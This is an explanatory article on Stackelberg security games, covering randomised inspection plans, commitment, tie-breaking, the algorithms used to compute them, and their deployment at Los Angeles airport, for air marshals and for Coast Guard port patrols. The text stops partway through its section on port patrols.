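# Security games: allocating limited inspections against strategic adversaries, from airport screening to audits and fraud detection

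## How the basic security game works

A security game is a mathematical model of a contest between a defender, who has too few guards, inspectors or auditors to check everything, and an attacker, who learns how the defender inspects and then chooses where to strike. It is part of game theory, the study of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide. A target is anything the attacker can strike and the defender can inspect, such as an airport terminal, a flight, a patient's record or a claim for benefits. The solution to the game is a random inspection plan, which gives the probability that someone will be checking each target.

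The model's full name is the Stackelberg security game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, whose work on competing firms paired a leader who moves first with a follower who responds. Sinha, Nguyen and colleagues (2015), in *From physical security to cybersecurity*, trace the name to a 2009 paper by Christopher Kiekintveld and co-workers. By then the police at Los Angeles International Airport had been using a program of this kind for two years to place road checkpoints and dog patrols. Researchers have since applied the model to areas including ticket inspection, wildlife protection and privacy audits. In its basic form the game has one defender, one attacker and a single attack. Each player knows what every outcome is worth to the other, the attacker makes no mistakes, and the defender controls only where the inspections go.

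### Payoffs and coverage

Each target has four payoffs, which give the value of an attack there to the defender and to the attacker, both when a guard covers the target and when no guard does. In *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues give an example in which an attack on a covered target is worth 5 to the defender and −10 to the attacker, while an attack on an uncovered target is worth −20 to the defender and 30 to the attacker. The units are arbitrary. The payoffs already include the penalty for a caught attacker, which the defender treats as fixed.

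Covering a target must help the defender and hurt the attacker, but their interests need not be exact opposites. An attacker may care about propaganda value or the cost of mounting the attack, which may matter little to the defender. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, point out that both sides can gain when an attacker switches from a sensitive, heavily defended target to an undefended one that the defender hardly values.

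The payoffs depend only on which target the attacker strikes and whether a guard covers it. If an attack on terminal 1 succeeds, the loss is the same whether the guard was at terminal 2 or terminal 3. The model therefore leaves out some real situations, such as a guard at terminal 2 who could run across to terminal 1. There are about 17 trillion ways to place ten guards at 100 targets, but because of this assumption the defender can describe a random plan with just 100 numbers, one for each target. Each number is the target's coverage probability, c, which is the chance that a guard covers it when the defender draws the day's placement at random. Either player's expected payoff from an attack on that target is then c times the covered payoff plus (1 − c) times the uncovered payoff.

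### One guard and two targets

A small example shows most of what the model can do. The defender has one guard, who can stand at either of two targets.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 4 | −5 | −3 | 5 |
| Target 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

If the defender always posts the guard at target 1, the more valuable target, an attacker who notices will strike target 2 unopposed, and the defender gets −1. If the guard is always at target 2, the attacker strikes target 1 and the defender gets −5. A defender who alternates between the two on a fixed timetable also gets −5, because the attacker can wait for a day when the guard is at target 2 and then strike target 1.

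Randomising removes the pattern, but the defender still has to choose the right probabilities. Let c be the probability that target 1 is covered, so target 2 is covered with probability 1 − c. The attacker's expected payoff is −3c + 5(1 − c) = 5 − 8c from attacking target 1 and −(1 − c) + c = 2c − 1 from attacking target 2. The defender's expected payoffs from these attacks are 9c − 5 and 2 − 3c, respectively.

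| Coverage of target 1 | Attacker's payoff at target 1 | Attacker's payoff at target 2 | Attack falls on | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | target 2 | −1 |
| 5/6 | −1.67 | 0.67 | target 2 | −0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | target 1 (tie) | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | target 1 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | −1 | target 1 | −5 |

An even split covers target 2 more than it should, so the attacker goes for target 1. Weighting the targets by what the defender loses when each is uncovered, 5 against 1, gives target 1 coverage of 5/6. The result is the same −0.5, because the attacker switches to target 2, which now has too little coverage. Ordóñez and colleagues make both criticisms in general terms: equal treatment does not account for differences between targets, and weighting by value does not account for an attacker who adjusts to the weights. They add that a defender who plans from past attack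 frequencies will lag behind an intelligent opponent.

The best plan covers target 1 with probability 0.6. At that coverage, the attacker's expected payoffs, 5 − 8c at target 1 and 2c − 1 at target 2, both equal 0.2, and an attack on target 1 gives the defender 0.4. If the defender covers target 1 more, the attacker moves to target 2, where the defender gets less than 0.2. If the defender covers it less, the attacker stays at target 1 and meets the guard less often. The defender has to draw each day's placement with a computer or another random device because, as Ordóñez and colleagues note, people asked to behave randomly easily fall into patterns.

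### Commitment

The calculation assumed that the defender fixes the probability 0.6 in advance and keeps to it, which game theorists call commitment, and that the attacker can learn it. A Stackelberg equilibrium consists of the defender's best plan to commit to and the attacker's best response to that plan. Because the guard's location is drawn at random each day, an attacker who has watched for a year may know the probabilities but still does not know where the guard will be tomorrow.

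The defender needs some discipline to keep to the plan. If the attacker is sure to strike target 1, posting the guard there every day would raise the defender's payoff to 4, but the attacker would soon switch to target 2.

The model assumes that the attacker knows the plan, partly because there is evidence that attackers do research. Korzhyk and colleagues cite a terrorist manual according to which much of the information used in planning attacks comes from public sources. The assumption is also cautious, because a plan that allows for surveillance does no worse when surveillance happens. Suppose that the defender relies on secrecy, guesses that the attacker will choose the more valuable target, and always guards target 1. The defender gets 4 if the guess is right, but −1 if the attacker has been watching. The 0.6 plan gives the defender 0.4 or 0.2, depending on the target, whatever the attacker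 has seen.

Commitment can also benefit the leader. An and Tambe show this in *Stackelberg Security Games (SSG) Basics and Application Overview* with a general two-player game in which the leader chooses between a and b and the follower chooses between c and d. With the leader's payoff listed first, playing a yields (3, 1) if the follower plays c and (5, 0) if the follower plays d, while playing b yields (2, 0) and (4, 2). Without commitment, the leader always prefers a, because it gives her one more than b whatever the follower does. The follower therefore plays c, and the leader gets 3. If she can commit to b, the follower plays d and she gets 4. If she commits to tossing a fair coin between a and b, the follower still plays d, and she gets 4.5 on average.

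This holds well beyond the example. In *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, von Stengel and Zamir (2010) proved that a leader who can commit to a random plan does at least as well in equilibrium as in any equilibrium of the same game without commitment. The main reason is that the leader could always commit to whatever she would have played anyway, and the follower's best responses to it would be the same as before.

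### When the attacker cannot watch

Some security measures, such as undercover officers, are hard to observe, and some attackers do not bother with surveillance. In these cases, each player chooses without knowing the other's strategy, and the usual solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone.

In the Nash equilibrium of the two-target game, the defender guards target 1 with probability 0.6, the same as under commitment. With any other coverage, the attacker would strictly prefer one target and strike it for certain. The defender would then guard that target for certain, and the attacker would switch to the other. The attacker must also randomise, so that the defender does equally well guarding either target. If the attacker strikes target 1 with probability a, guarding target 1 earns the defender 4a − (1 − a) = 5a − 1, and guarding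 target 2 earns −5a + 2(1 − a) = 2 − 7a. These are equal at a = 1/4, so the attacker strikes target 2 three times out of four and the defender gets 0.25. This is less than the 0.4 under commitment only because the attacks are distributed differently between the targets.

Korzhyk and colleagues showed in 2011 that this agreement in coverage holds across a broad class of security games, in which every coverage plan that is optimal under commitment is also a Nash equilibrium plan. A defender can therefore use the committed plan without knowing whether an attacker is watching.

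Their proof begins with the game without commitment. The defender's best placement of the guard depends only on how likely each target is to be attacked and how much a guard there would improve the defender's payoff. One can therefore replace the defender's payoffs with the negative of the attacker's and rescale the attack probabilities to compensate, without changing the equilibrium coverage. The new game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss, so the equilibrium coverage minimizes the attacker's best available payoff. In the example, that payoff is the larger of 5 − 8c and 2c − 1, which is smallest at c = 0.6, where it equals 0.2.

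Suppose a defender who can commit chooses a plan that gives the attacker a higher expected payoff than this minimum. Then another plan can add coverage to every target the attacker finds most attractive, in amounts that keep them the most attractive. The attacker still strikes one of these targets but meets a guard more often, so the defender does better, and the original plan cannot have been optimal.

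That last step requires the freedom to adjust coverage one target at a time. In some applications, one guard covers a set of targets together, called a schedule, such as an air marshal's outbound and return flights. The theorem therefore requires that a guard who can cover a schedule can also cover any part of it alone. This is automatically true when each guard covers one target. The theorem also requires that the attacker strike only one target.

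Korzhyk and colleagues give an example in which the first condition fails. One guard protects four targets and can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. The attacker will not attack 3 or 4 under any plan. An attack on target 1 gives the defender 10 if it is covered and 9 if not, while an attack on target 2 gives −2 if it is covered and −3 if not. Without commitment, the guard always covers targets 1 and 2, the attacker prefers target 2, and the defender gets −2. With commitment, the guard covers targets 3 and 4 half the time. This leaves target 1 exposed enough that the attacker chooses it over target 2, and the defender gets 9.5 on average.

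The defender's best committed strategy can also differ from the equilibrium strategy when the attacker strikes several targets at once. In one example, the defender has one guard and the attacker strikes two of three targets. The defender loses 11 if the sensitive target is attacked, or 10 if it is guarded, and loses 3 if either ordinary target is attacked, or nothing if it is guarded. A defender who commits to a plan the attacker can see guards the sensitive target with probability 2/3, which deters an attack there, and expects to lose 5 in total at the other two. If the attacker cannot see the plan, the defender cannot use it to deter attacks. The guard saves only 1 at the sensitive target but 3 at either of the others, so in equilibrium the defender leaves the sensitive target unguarded and expects to lose 12.5.

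To see how often such cases arise, the same researchers generated 1,000 random games with ten targets for each of many settings. With a single attack and schedules of two or three targets, the committed plan failed to be a Nash plan in under 6 per cent of games, and in none once the number of schedules was large. With two or three simultaneous attacks, it failed often. The percentages are only a rough guide, because random payoffs may not resemble those of a real airport, but the difference between one attack and several was large.

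Under narrower conditions the plan is also unique. Every guard must be able to cover any single target, and no target may give the attacker, when fully covered, exactly the minimised payoff, which Korzhyk and colleagues write as E\*. Every target worth attacking then has the coverage

c = (attacker's uncovered payoff − E\*) / (attacker's uncovered payoff − attacker's covered payoff)

and the remaining targets have none. With E\* = 0.2 the example gives 4.8/8 = 0.6 for target 1 and 0.8/2 = 0.4 for target 2. The defender's own payoffs do not appear in the formula at all. They affect only which of the equally attractive targets she hopes the attacker will pick.

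The players also need different information in the two models. A defender who commits to a plan needs to know the attacker's payoffs, while the attacker needs to know only the plan. In a Nash equilibrium, the attacker must work out the defender's plan from the defender's payoffs, an assumption that Korzhyk and colleagues consider much harder to justify in practice.

### Computing the plan

With two targets, the defender can find the best plan with a little algebra. For larger games, the standard method comes from *Computing the optimal strategy to commit to*, a 2006 paper by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm. The defender's payoff is hard to maximize directly because it jumps whenever a small change in coverage sends the attacker to a different target. To avoid these jumps, the defender assumes the attacker will strike a particular target and finds the coverage probabilities that maximize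 her payoff from that attack, provided no other target would give the attacker a higher payoff. Her payoff and all the constraints are linear in the probabilities, so this is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly even when it is large. She solves one program for each target and uses the plan with the highest payoff.

In the example, the program for target 1 maximises 9c − 5 subject to 5 − 8c ≥ 2c − 1, or c ≤ 0.6. Its solution is c = 0.6, with a payoff of 0.4. The program for target 2 maximises 2 − 3c subject to c ≥ 0.6, and gives a payoff of 0.2 at the same coverage. The defender takes the higher payoff, 0.4. Some programs have no solution because no plan would make their target the attacker's best choice, and the defender can drop these. Conitzer and Korzhyk later showed, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, how to merge the programs into a single one.

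When any guard can cover any target, the only unknowns are the coverage probabilities, which must lie between 0 and 1 and add up to no more than the number of guards. If guards must follow schedules, some sets of probabilities that meet these conditions correspond to no possible assignment of guards. The problem also gets harder when the defender faces one of several types of attacker with different payoffs and does not know which. Finding the best plan is then NP-hard, and no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

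### Ties

The defender's payoff of 0.4 in the example depends on an assumption implicit in the linear programs, that the attacker breaks ties in the defender's favour. At coverage 0.6, the attacker gains 0.2 from either target and has no reason to prefer target 1, but an attack on target 2 would leave the defender with 0.2. The solution under this assumption is called the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, and nearly all work on security games uses it. In the weak version, the attacker breaks ties against the defender.

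How the attacker breaks ties can greatly affect the defender's payoff. Sinha, Fang and colleagues, in *Stackelberg Security Games* (2018), solve a game with four targets and two guards in which the best coverage probabilities are 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The attacker's expected payoff is then zero at every target. The strong equilibrium, which assumes that ties are broken in the defender's favour, has the attacker choose target 1, giving the defender an expected payoff of −0.5. An attack on target 4 would be equally good for the attacker but would give the defender −4.67. *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games* (2018) warns that a leader who wrongly counts on favourable ties can suffer an arbitrarily large loss.

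The usual reply is that the defender does not need the attacker to break ties in her favour. If she lowers the coverage of target 1 from 0.6 to 0.599, the attacker gets 0.208 at target 1 and 0.198 at target 2, and so strictly prefers target 1. The defender then receives 0.391, and by shifting less she can come as close to 0.4 as she likes. Theorists favour the strong version because the game has no best plan when ties go against the defender. She can approach 0.4 but never reach it, since her payoff drops to 0.2 when coverage is exactly 0.6.

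The reply can fail when schedules are rigid. If a marshal can cover two flights only as a pair, and both are worth the same to the attacker, no small shift in coverage can break the tie between them. A small shift also helps little if the defender has slightly misjudged the attacker's preferences. If an unopposed attack on target 2 is really worth 1.2 to the attacker instead of 1, then at coverage 0.599 attacking target 2 is worth about 0.32. The attacker chooses target 2, and the defender gets about 0.2.

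Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that random plans normally have this fragility. They call a commitment unstable if the follower has another best answer to it that leaves the leader strictly worse off. If payoffs are drawn from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader's optimal commitment is unique and is either a single fixed action, which is stable, or a random plan, which is unstable. This is because a random plan that is the only optimum must lie on a boundary where two of the follower's answers tie, as 0.6 does, and the leader's payoffs from those two answers would be equal only by coincidence.

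They also show that when the leader's payoffs are uniformly random, the drop is rarely tiny relative to the range of payoffs. If the payoffs range from −W to W, the probability that the optimal plan is random and the drop is smaller than Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W.

Von Stengel and Zamir showed that in almost all games, the leader can get arbitrarily close to the optimistic payoff even if the follower breaks ties against her. Bulinski and colleagues add that the closer she gets, the smaller the follower's mistake has to be to leave her with the bad outcome. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because responses that are equally good for the follower are equally bad for the leader.

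The theorem covers general games in which every combination of actions has its own payoff. In a security game with three or more targets, some combinations share a payoff, because an attack on target 1 pays the same whether the lone guard stands at target 2 or target 3. A result for "almost all payoffs" may not hold in such special cases, but the conclusion is still true for many of them. Where the coverage formula above applies, the optimal plan leaves the attacker indifferent between at least two targets, and the defender will rarely value attacks on them equally.

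A defender who worries about this can give up some of the optimistic payoff for safety. If she covers target 1 with probability 7/12, a little under 0.6, she gets 0.25 whichever target the attacker strikes, so she need not assume anything about ties or how well the attacker reasons. Robust plans are harder to calculate in larger games. Bulinski and colleagues recommend them but concede that the existing methods for finding them do not scale. Sinha and colleagues reported in 2015, well before the theorem, that some of the later applications had replaced the strong Stackelberg equilibrium with more robust solutions.

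## Airport checkpoints and air marshals

In August 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using a program called ARMOR (Assistant for Randomized Monitoring over Routes), written by a group at the University of Southern California, to decide where to place road checkpoints. In November they also began using it to assign bomb-sniffing dogs to the airport's eight terminals. The airport handled 60 to 70 million passengers a year, and several people had been caught plotting to attack it. Passengers and their bags already went through screening, but the police had too few officers to stop cars on every inbound road or patrol every terminal all day.

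Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the police had previously tried to vary their checkpoints by making a checkpoint active one day and inactive the next. An attacker who drove past a checkpoint on Monday therefore knew that the same road would be open on Tuesday.

### From police knowledge to a schedule

In the checkpoint game, the targets are the inbound roads. The attacker picks one or does not attack. The payoffs for each road depend on how capable the attacker is, how much damage an attacker could do by that route, and how likely a checkpoint there is to catch the attacker, which is less likely in heavy traffic.

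The police had to supply these numbers. Experts estimated the attackers' payoffs from intelligence. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, the experts provided confidential formulas that turn conditions such as passenger load, the cost of the infrastructure and the likely publicity into payoffs. ARMOR stored the results for a wide range of conditions and built a separate game for each time slot on each day, so officers did not have to enter payoffs whenever they wanted a schedule.

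Pita and colleagues illustrate ARMOR's output with two checkpoints and three roads, A, B and C, of which only A and B are valuable. A likely solution is to put the checkpoints on A and B with probability 0.70, A and C with probability 0.15, and B and C with probability 0.15. This covers A and B with probability 0.85 each and C with probability 0.30. ARMOR then draws one of the three pairs at random and shows it to the officer in a spreadsheet.

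The officer could override the draw by forcing a checkpoint at a given time, forbidding one, or requiring at least one within a set of time slots. The designers included these options because officers might have specific intelligence that the program lacked. But frequent overrides would make the checkpoints predictable. If an officer always forbids checkpoints on road C, an attacker who notices can drive in that way without passing one. ARMOR therefore showed a warning when an officer forced a combination with a very low probability or forbade one with a high probability, but it left the decision to the officer.

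The first schedules for the dog patrols specified exactly what handlers had to do. The handlers disliked this and preferred a looser schedule that let them respond to events in the terminal.

### Several types of attacker

The basic model assumes that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs, but the airport police did not know whether they would face a well-financed terrorist group or an amateur, and the two might value the same targets differently. ARMOR therefore uses a Bayesian Stackelberg game, in which the attacker belongs to one of several types, each with its own payoffs. The defender knows how likely each type is but not which one will come, and must choose a single plan for all of them. Each type learns the plan and attacks the target that is best for it under that plan.

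Jain, An and Tambe's *Security Games Applied to Real-World* gives payoffs for a game with two types and two targets. Suppose there is one guard.

| | Defender, covered | Defender, uncovered | Attacker, covered | Attacker, uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 at target 1 | 10 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Type 1 at target 2 | 0 | −10 | −1 | 1 |
| Type 2 at target 1 | 5 | −4 | −2 | 1 |
| Type 2 at target 2 | 4 | −5 | −1 | 2 |

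Again, c is the coverage of target 1. A type 1 attacker expects a payoff of 1 − 2c from target 1 and 2c − 1 from target 2, so he switches to target 2 once c exceeds 1/2. A type 2 attacker expects 1 − 3c from target 1 and 3c − 1 from target 2, so he switches once c exceeds 1/3. The defender's best coverage against type 1 alone is 1/2, which gives her a payoff of 5. Against type 2 alone, it is 1/3, which gives her 1.

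When the attacker may be either type, the best plan has c between 1/3 and 1/2, so that type 1 attacks target 1 and type 2 attacks target 2. If p is the probability of type 1, the defender's expected payoff is 10cp + (4 − 9c)(1 − p). This rises with c when p is above 9/19 (about 47 per cent) and falls when p is below it. If p is 20 per cent, she should choose c = 1/3, which gives an expected payoff of 1.47. If the two types are equally likely, she should choose c = 1/2, which gives 2.25.

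To choose a plan, the defender needs to know only whether p is above or below 47 per cent. Pita and colleagues found something similar in a test with two attacker types and two checkpoints. The best plan hardly changed as the probability of one type went from 0.1 to 0.9, and changed noticeably only near the extremes, where one type was almost certain.

### How DOBSS avoids listing the responses

The method from the previous section solves one linear program for each target the attacker might strike. With several types of attacker, it needs one for each combination of responses. The example has four combinations, such as "type 1 attacks target 1 and type 2 attacks target 2". In the largest game for the dog patrols, each type had eight options: attacking one of seven terminals or not attacking. The police considered four types necessary, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 combinations. The Harsanyi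 transformation merges all the types into a single attacker with 4,096 options.

ARMOR used an algorithm that skips this step. Paruchuri, Pearce and colleagues named it DOBSS, for Decomposed Optimal Bayesian Stackelberg Solver, in *Playing Games for Security* (2008). It relies on the types not affecting one another. Once the defender has fixed a plan, each type's best target depends only on that type's own payoffs, so the defender's expected payoff is the average of her payoffs against each type, weighted by the types' probabilities.

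DOBSS gives each type a set of switches, one for each option. A switch q equals 1 if the type chooses that option and 0 if it does not, and each type must have exactly one switch on. Let u be what the type would get from an option under the defender's plan, and let a be the best payoff available to that type. For every option, the program requires

0 ≤ a − u ≤ (1 − q)M

where M is a very large number. The left-hand inequality makes a at least as large as the payoff from every option. If q = 1, the right-hand side is zero, so u must equal a, and the chosen option really is a best response. If q = 0, the right-hand side is so large that it has no effect.

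The defender's expected payoff contains products of her probabilities and the switches, which a linear program cannot include. DOBSS replaces each product with a new variable and adds constraints that keep the new variables consistent. This gives a single mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Four types with eight options each need only 32 switches. Paruchuri and colleagues proved that this program gives the same answer as the game with all the combinations written out.

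The problem is still NP-hard, but in practice a solver can usually reject large groups of switch settings at once. Pita and colleagues compared the two methods on a week of dog patrols, with 784 possible actions for the police. The older method could not finish within 20 minutes with more than two types, while DOBSS solved the game with four types in under 80 seconds.

### Too many flights to list

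The Federal Air Marshal Service places undercover officers on flights to and from the United States. Its problem resembles the airport's, with flights as the targets, but is much larger. There are tens of thousands of commercial flights a day and, by public estimates, thousands of marshals. The same research group wrote a second program, IRIS (Intelligent Randomization in Scheduling), for the service, which reviewed it and began a pilot on international flights in October 2009.

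Even entering the payoffs was a problem, because each flight has four. In *IRIS*, Tsai, Rathi and colleagues tested the program on a week of real flights between the United States and an unnamed region. Entering every payoff for the 2,571 flights would have taken 10,284 numbers. Users instead enter values for attributes that many flights share, such as the origin or destination city, and IRIS combines them into payoffs by formula. In the test, users had to enter only 114 values, and adding flights would not change that number.

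DOBSS could not handle the rest of the problem because it needs a list of everything the defender might do. The week of flights allowed 2,416 tours, each a sequence of flights that would bring a marshal back home. If 20 marshals could fly any of these tours and each took a different one, there would be more than 10^49 possible assignments, too many for any computer to store.

IRIS used an algorithm called ERASER-C, which replaces the list with one probability for each tour, or for each combination of tour and home office when marshals are based in different cities. The coverage of a flight is the sum of the probabilities on the tours that include it. Coverage is enough to calculate the payoffs because, as in the basic model, they depend only on whether a marshal is on the attacked flight. The program needs a few thousand numbers at most, and it solved every test on the week of flights within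 15 minutes.

Tsai and colleagues explain why treating each tour as one target, though simpler, gives a poor plan. Suppose that flights A and B are of medium value, C is extremely valuable and D is worth very little. Marshals must fly A with B, or C with D, and the two pairs have the same total value. Covering both pairs equally would make sense if the attacker had to choose between pairs, but an attacker can choose a single flight and would choose C. The defender should therefore cover C and D more often than A and B, even though this wastes some protection on D.

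The tours also limit which coverage probabilities are possible. Ordóñez and colleagues give the case of one marshal and three flights, with one tour covering flights 1 and 2 and the other covering flights 2 and 3. The defender might want to cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each and leave flight 2 alone. One marshal could do this if flights could be assigned separately, but both tours include flight 2, so it would be covered every time. ERASER-C avoids such impossible combinations by assigning probabilities to tours and calculating each flight's coverage from them.

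### From probabilities back to assignments

A set of probabilities is useful only if it is implementable, meaning that the defender can turn it into a daily random draw of real assignments. When each guard covers one target, every set of probabilities that satisfies the basic limits is implementable, even if some guards can reach only certain targets. Korzhyk, Conitzer and Parr (2010) show this in *Complexity of Computing Optimal Stackelberg Strategies in Security Resource Allocation Games*, using the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem from linear algebra.

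Suppose there are two dogs and three terminals, and the second dog cannot work in terminal 1. The linear program returns these probabilities:

| | Terminal 1 | Terminal 2 | Terminal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dog 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Coverage | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

If the handlers drew a terminal for each dog separately, both dogs would go to terminal 2 with probability 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, which would reduce its coverage from 0.7 to 0.58. The handlers need a joint draw that never sends both dogs to the same terminal.

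The theorem applies to any table of numbers between 0 and 1 in which no row or column adds up to more than 1. Every such table is a weighted average of tables that contain only zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. Each of these simpler tables is a real assignment, because it sends each dog to at most one terminal and each terminal gets at most one dog. The weights are the probabilities with which to draw them. Here the draw is:

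| Probability | Dog 1 | Dog 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Terminal 1 | Terminal 2 |
| 0.3 | Terminal 1 | Terminal 3 |
| 0.3 | Terminal 2 | Terminal 3 |
| 0.2 | Terminal 3 | Terminal 2 |

Dog 1 is in terminal 1 with probability 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, as required, and similar sums give the other entries. Even in large problems, the draw needs a manageable number of assignments, and a known algorithm finds them quickly.

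The guarantee can fail when each guard covers two targets. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example that can be pictured as six flights in two triangles. Each of three marshals can cover any two flights in the same triangle, which gives six possible pairs. Assigning a marshal to each pair with probability 1/2 uses three marshals on average. Each flight belongs to two pairs, so its coverage appears to be 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which would mean it has a marshal every day.

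No real assignment can do this. With three marshals, one of the triangles gets at most one, so at least one of its flights has no marshal. The calculation is wrong because it adds up the probabilities for a flight as if two marshals never covered it at once. Two marshals in the same triangle always overlap, since any two pairs share a flight. To give all six flights the highest equal coverage, the defender sends two marshals to different pairs in one triangle and one marshal to the other, choosing the triangles and pairs at random. This covers each flight with probability 5/6.

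Each round trip joins an outbound flight to a return flight, so round trips cannot form triangles. If the marshals are interchangeable, the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem can again turn the coverage probabilities into a random draw of actual assignments. But marshals live in different cities and cannot all fly the same round trips. Suppose there are two outbound flights, A and B, and two return flights, X and Y. One marshal can fly A and X or B and Y, while the other can fly A and Y or B and X. If each marshal takes either trip with probability 1/2, the two marshals' probabilities of being on any given flight add up to 1. Yet whichever trips they take, they share one flight and leave another without a marshal.

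### Which schedules are hard to compute

An algorithm that ignores this problem may return a plan that nobody can carry out. Korzhyk and colleagues worked out when a fast algorithm can find the best plan that marshals can fly. In the table, "fast" means the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

| | One target each | Outbound and return pairs | Any pairs | Three or more targets |
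|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interchangeable guards | fast | fast | fast | NP-hard |
| Guards with different abilities | fast | NP-hard | NP-hard | NP-hard |

These results are for a single type of attacker, so the difficulty is separate from the one DOBSS addresses. The hard cases remain hard even in zero-sum games.

The proof for tours of three flights starts from a puzzle known to be NP-hard. Given a collection of objects and a list of permitted groups of three, the puzzle is to determine whether some of the groups can cover every object exactly once. In the corresponding security game, each object is a flight, each group is a tour, and there is one marshal for every three flights. The defender gets 1 if the attacked flight has a marshal and 0 otherwise. She can guarantee a payoff of 1 only if the marshals can cover every flight, which is possible only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method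 for finding the best plan would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly.

The two triangles are an example of "any pairs" with interchangeable guards, a case that can be solved quickly. The simple probabilities fail there, but another method works. It starts with a few real assignments and repeatedly searches for the best one to add. With pairs, that search is a version of a matching problem, for which good algorithms exist.

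The air marshals' problem is among the hard cases, but a similar approach, called branch-and-price, still works well on many examples. Jain, An and Tambe describe the version for air marshals, an algorithm named ASPEN. It begins with a small set of complete assignments, each of which gives every marshal a tour. One program finds the best random plan using only those assignments. A second program uses the result to find the missing assignment that could raise the defender's payoff the most. ASPEN adds that assignment and repeats both steps until no further assignment would help. In the example with two triangles, if all the flights are equally valuable, ASPEN would end with a plan that leaves each flight without a marshal one day in six.

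This is the "price" part of the method, named for the price that the second program assigns to covering each flight when it looks for the assignment with the best total. The "branch" part deals with the attacker's choice. The defender would normally have to repeat the calculation for every flight the attacker might choose. ASPEN first quickly computes an upper limit on the defender's gain in each case, and skips the cases that cannot beat the best plan found so far. Every plan it considers is a mixture of real assignments, so the result needs no conversion. An and Tambe name ASPEN as the algorithm that IRIS uses to schedule marshals.

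ASPEN can still be slow in the worst case. Jain, An and Tambe report that, across several kinds of security game, the hardest examples tend to be those in which the defender has about half the resources needed to cover every target. Problems are easier when the defender has very few guards, because there is little to decide, or nearly enough guards, because most targets can have one.

### Did the systems work?

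Most of the numerical evidence comes from simulations. *Software Assistants for Randomized Patrol Planning for the LAX Airport Police* (Jain, Tsai and colleagues, 2010) compared game-theoretic plans for the dog patrols with plans that treated every terminal alike. In four games with the actual payoffs, the defender's average payoff was −1.47 with six dogs placed uniformly at random and 1.11 with three dogs placed by the algorithm. Tsai and colleagues tested air marshal schedules using real flights but invented payoffs. The defender did 19 per cent worse with uniform random schedules than with IRIS, and 9 per cent worse with schedules weighted by flight value.

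A gain was expected in these simulations because the algorithm finds the best plan against an attacker who has the model's payoffs and responds exactly as the model assumes, and the simulated attacker was built that way. The simulations show that the gain can be large if the model is right, but they cannot test whether real attackers have those payoffs or respond that way.

Another simulation compared ARMOR with the airport's earlier practice. Jain and colleagues report that the police had rotated checkpoints in a cycle with some random changes, but had never put a checkpoint in the same place two days running. The researchers imitated this with a strict cycle and with a random choice that excluded the previous day's road. In the simulation, the police placed one checkpoint on one of five roads, and the attacker watched for up to 100 days and looked for patterns. ARMOR's plan gave the defender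 a higher average payoff than either strategy. This simulation was a fairer test of predictability because the attacker had to discover the patterns, but the payoffs were random numbers and the two strategies only approximated what the police had done.

There is also some evidence from the field. By January 2009, officers at checkpoints scheduled by ARMOR had inspected 285,589 vehicles. Officers found four drug offences in the 15 months before the program arrived and 30 in 2008. They also found more firearms, and one find in January 2009 included 16 handguns and four rifles. Jain and colleagues warn against reading much into the increase, because the number of checkpoints had changed too. Even if it hadn't, the counts would be ambiguous, because better checkpoints catch more of the people who bring weapons but may also deter people from bringing them. Drug offenders also differ from the attackers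 the police had in mind when they estimated the payoffs.

The people who used the systems viewed them favourably. The airport's police director said that ARMOR "makes travelers safer", and an assistant chief told a congressional committee that it was part of the reason the airport had become safer. Outside transport security experts called ARMOR a key part of the airport's defences. The air marshal service evaluated IRIS itself and went ahead with the pilot, but it did not publish the results. Jain and colleagues consider continued use perhaps the most conclusive evidence for the two programs. They also take officers' decision not to change ARMOR's schedules as a sign of quality, though officers might also have left the schedules alone because making them by hand had been a lot of work. Adoption is good evidence that the programs were practical, but weaker evidence that they prevented attacks.

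A direct test of the new schedules would have been very difficult, and Jain and colleagues did not run one. They considered alternating between the old and new schedules over periods of six months to a year, but the number of travellers, the economy, world politics and the attackers themselves would all have had to stay the same throughout. The switching would also have distorted the results, because an attacker who had spent months watching a mixture of old and new schedules would not behave like one who had watched only the new ones.

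## Port and wildlife patrols

ARMOR and IRIS are designed for an attacker who never makes a mistake. Under that assumption, an attacker who values one target at 0.20 and another at 0.19 will always attack the first. In April 2011 the US Coast Guard began scheduling patrols in the Port of Boston with PROTECT (Port Resilience Operational/Tactical Enforcement to Combat Terrorism), a program that drops this assumption. An, Ordóñez and colleagues (2013), who describe PROTECT in *A Deployed Quantal Response-Based Patrol Planning System for the U.S. Coast Guard*, believe it was the first security system in real use to plan for attackers who usually, but not always, choose the better target.

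### Patrolling a port

The targets are pieces of critical infrastructure around the port. In the designers' first attempt, a boat could go from any target to almost any other. This required travel times for hundreds of pairs of targets, didn't account for a crew's ability to watch several targets at once, and looked like micromanagement of the crews. The designers therefore grouped nearby targets into patrol areas, and used nine of these areas in their Boston tests.

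A patrol starts and ends at the base, stays within a time limit, and includes an activity in every area it enters, even if that activity is only passing by. Longer activities are more likely to catch an attacker, so a visit can partly cover a target. If a boat visits a target on half of its patrols and its activity there would stop an attack with probability 0.6, the target's coverage is 0.3.

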